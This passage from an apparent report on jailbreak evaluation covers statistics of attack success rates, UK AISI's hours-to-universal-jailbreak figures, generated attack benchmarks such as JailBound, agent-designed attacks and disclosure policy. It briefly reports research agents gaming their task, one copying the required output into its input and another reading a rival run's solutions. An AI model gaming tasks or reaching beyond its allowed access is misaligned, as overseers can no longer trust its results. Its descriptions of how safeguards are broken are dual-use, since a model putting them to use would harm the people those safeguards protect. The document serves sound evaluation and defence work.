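The testers can say with 95% confidence that the overall success rate is below about 1.1%. For a single cell with no successes on 24 requests, the upper limit is 11.7%, so a test with no successes overall could still miss a serious weakness to one kind of attack.

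The 1.1% limit also holds only for requests and attacks chosen in the same way as those in the test. MLCommons, for example, didn't choose its seeds at random, since two reviewers favoured short, direct requests that were easy to disguise. More importantly, a template from an untested family might work on every request even though no prompt in the test succeeded, and an attacker who adapts is looking for such a template. Sending 26,400 prompts of the same kinds without a success would lower the limit to about 0.01%, but it still wouldn't show whether templates from other families work.

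The judge needs checking separately for each family, because its errors depend on the kind of reply. A person should read every reply that the judge flags as a success. If the reply is useless, the attack should resume with its remaining budget, since a false alarm could otherwise end a search that was about to succeed.

Finding the successes that the judge missed takes more reading. If 1% of the replies it passes are harmful, and the errors are independent, then 63% of requests with 100 passed replies contain at least one uncounted success. Reading 50 passed replies from a family and finding no harm shows only that the harmful share is probably below 5.8%. To get that limit below 1%, a reader would have to check 299 replies and find no harm in any of them.

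### Hours of expert work

Testers can also measure how much work it takes to break a system. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives the best-known such figures. AISI's experts pose as attackers and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak that gets a high rate of compliance. By the time of the report, they had found one for every system they had tested.

Two later sources add figures for 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's result for GPT-5.5, and the GPT-5.6 system card covers the next model.

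| System | Type of request | Time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| An unnamed leading model | biological misuse | 10 minutes, with an attack already public |
| Another, released six months later | biological misuse | over 7 hours, with a new attack |
| GPT-5.5 | malicious hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | malicious hacking | often within hours, in every round |

The first two rows are the main evidence that some safeguards have improved. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads AISI's red team, credits companies' deliberate investment in defences more than any general increase in the models' intelligence. The roughly 40-fold gap is also unlikely to be luck. If each figure came from one search, the two models were equally hard to break, and the chance of finding a jailbreak were the same in every minute, one search would take at least 42 times as long as the other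 in only about 5% of cases (2 ÷ 43).

Davies also mentions a tenfold gap between providers, 30 minutes for one and five hours for the other. On the same assumptions, a gap at least that large would arise by chance 18% of the time (2 ÷ 11), so one pair of searches can't establish that the providers differ.

The table's times of seven hours in 2025 and six in 2026 don't establish a decline, because the requests differ and the testers' methods have changed. UK AISI took about five hours to break one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes to break it for other harms. In February 2026, UK AISI also introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, its automated method for attacking the best-defended systems, so an hour of its experts' time probably achieves more now than it did a year earlier.

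Expert hours also leave out the work done by software. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the red team using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a model that had refused a request. A competent attacker without that software would need far longer, and AISI expects that a novice would too. Davies himself calls time a rough measure. A fuller record would also include the queries, computing power and inside information used.

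Success rates from a fixed set of prompts are easier to collect and compare. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, OpenAI reports how often several models resisted the same static jailbreaks. On hacking requests, GPT-5.5 resisted 57.0% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 59.0% and GPT-6 Astra 91.5%. On high-risk biology, the figure rose from 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.3% for Astra, with a margin of error of less than two points. These are large improvements against those prompts, but the margin reflects only chance variation within the set, and nobody can work out from 97.3% how many hours a skilled attacker would need.

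An average number of queries or hours to first success can't include failed searches, because they never reach one. Leaving them out, as PAIR's average on GPT-4 does, makes a strong defence look weak. A median that includes the failures avoids this. In the invented test, the attacker model succeeded on half the requests within 100 prompts, so its median is at most 100. For distraction, the test shows only that the median is more than 100.

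Effort measured this way also covers only the first success. Once somebody shares a universal jailbreak, the next attacker can paste it in minutes.

### Benchmarks that write new prompts

If developers can train on a benchmark's prompts, its scores will rise whether or not the models become safer. Maple and colleagues cite BenchRisk, a study that found most public benchmarks stop being useful almost immediately. One remedy is to generate new prompts for every test, as JBDistill and *GuardVal* do.

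*JailBound*, from November 2026, uses a model to write jailbreak prompts from a request and a description of the kind of harm, the field (such as science or law enforcement) and the type of attack. The researchers relabelled public jailbreak collections in these terms and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 100,000 examples. Their benchmark has 26,554 prompts covering 169 combinations, and they used it to test 46 models. To cover a new field, a tester changes the description instead of collecting new jailbreaks.

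A second stage adapts the prompts to a model whose internals the tester can see. It adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model so that the model is more likely to comply and less likely to refuse. On Qwen2.5-14B, this raised the success rate from 18.3% to as much as 64.5%. The adjusted numbers don't correspond exactly to words, and in a separate check, converting them back into text lowered the success rate by 6.9 percentage points on average.

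One version of the search looks for prompts that keep working after small changes, and the other looks for prompts where small changes alter the outcome. The first generally did better on Qwen, the model under attack, but the second transferred better to every other model. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the transfer rate was 16.1% for the first and 25.5% for the second. A tester who kept only the prompts that worked best on Qwen would therefore have underestimated the risk to the other models.

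In the table of families and sources, all 169 combinations belong in a single column, because one model wrote the starting prompts. That model learned from public jailbreaks, and generating more prompts doesn't add to the benchmark's nine attack types. Regenerating the prompts stops a developer from memorising particular ones, but the developer can still train on thousands of others from the same generator, so testers would still need a second generator that the developer has never seen.

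New prompts also make it harder to compare one year with the next. Testers can deal with this by running every edition of the test on the same old open-weight model. If that model gives unsafe answers to 20% of last year's prompts and 30% of this year's, the new edition is probably harder, and a developer whose unsafe-answer rate stays at 20% has probably made progress.

### Research agents as a minimum test

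In *Claudini*, Panfilov and colleagues argue that a new defence should withstand a research agent that designs attacks against it, and that claims of robustness aren't credible otherwise. They regard their results as a lower limit on what such agents can do.

The reported figures suggest that developing the attacks takes far less computation than the final test. Against OpenAI's open-weight filter, each of the 100 trials in a run had a budget of 10^15 arithmetic operations, or 10^17 in total. The final test allowed 3 × 10^17 for each of 40 requests, or 1.2 × 10^19 in total, which is 120 times as much. These figures exclude the fees for running the agent, and the filter is a small model. Access is a bigger obstacle than expense, because the algorithms use the target's internals, so only the developer of a closed model could run the test on it.

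Reproducibility is the more serious problem. Two runs with the same agent and starting library produced very different algorithms, though they performed about equally well. Agents also find shortcuts. In the random-token experiment, GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts that it could copy the required output into the starting input. Another agent read the solutions of a rival run on the same computers and tried to build on them.

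Panfilov and colleagues published their algorithms and code, so other researchers can rerun the finished attack even if they can't repeat its discovery. Rerunning it is enough to prove that a defence fails. A claim that a defence survived is much harder to check, because the attacking agent may have had a bad run or too little time. A developer making that claim should report several independent runs, each with a budget fixed in advance, and the success rate at each budget level.

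### What to publish

Publishing an attack lets others check it, but it also lets developers train against it and criminals use it. Keeping it secret prevents both and leaves readers to trust the tester. MLCommons divides its material as follows:

| Material | Published | Available only to authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Results for each model | overall grade and Resilience Gap | results by type of harm and by attack category |
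| Results for all models together | by type of harm and by attack category | the individual responses |
| Attacks | the taxonomy | which attacks the benchmark uses, the finished prompts and the code |
| Judge | its stages, scoring rules and error rates | its component models, instructions and thresholds |

Maple and colleagues treated each decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm. They also adopted a member organisation's condition that detailed results for individual models must have margins of error. Version 1.0 can't provide full margins because its judge gives only yes-or-no answers and makes too many mistakes. Maple and colleagues therefore withheld those results for every type of harm, although child-safety experts had told them that such results would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation. They expect to publish the results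 later.

The arrangement allows some outside checking. Readers can see that the published error rates don't fit the benchmark's overall results, but only someone with the labelled responses can find out why. By October 2026, one member organisation had examined the attack code as part of the outside review. MLCommons could make later checks easier by publishing a digital fingerprint of the secret prompts before testing. Once it retired and released the prompts, anyone could confirm that it hadn't changed them.

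Secrecy also has practical limits. The plain requests come from a public practice set, so developers can already train on them. Testing a company's hosted model means sending the company the secret prompts, which is one reason MLCommons began with open-weight models that it could run under its own data-retention rules. A secret list is also still fixed, so it represents an adaptive attacker no better than a public one does.

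Panfilov and colleagues take the opposite view on disclosure, arguing that the weaknesses exist whether or not they are published and that silence helps only the attackers who would find them. The two policies conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different materials. Most criminals would have little use for an algorithm that needs a model's internals and a lot of computing power, but anyone can paste a universal jailbreak into a chat window.

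For jailbreaks of that kind, AISI reports the attack to the developer, which tries to block it. This resembles the disclosure of software flaws, and in September 2025 AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how well the comparison holds. Patching a software flaw usually removes it, but blocking one jailbreak may leave similar ones working. Outsiders may also be unable to confirm the fix. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI's report, and AISI couldn't verify the final version. With an open-weight model, the developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded, so early warning helps only with the next release.
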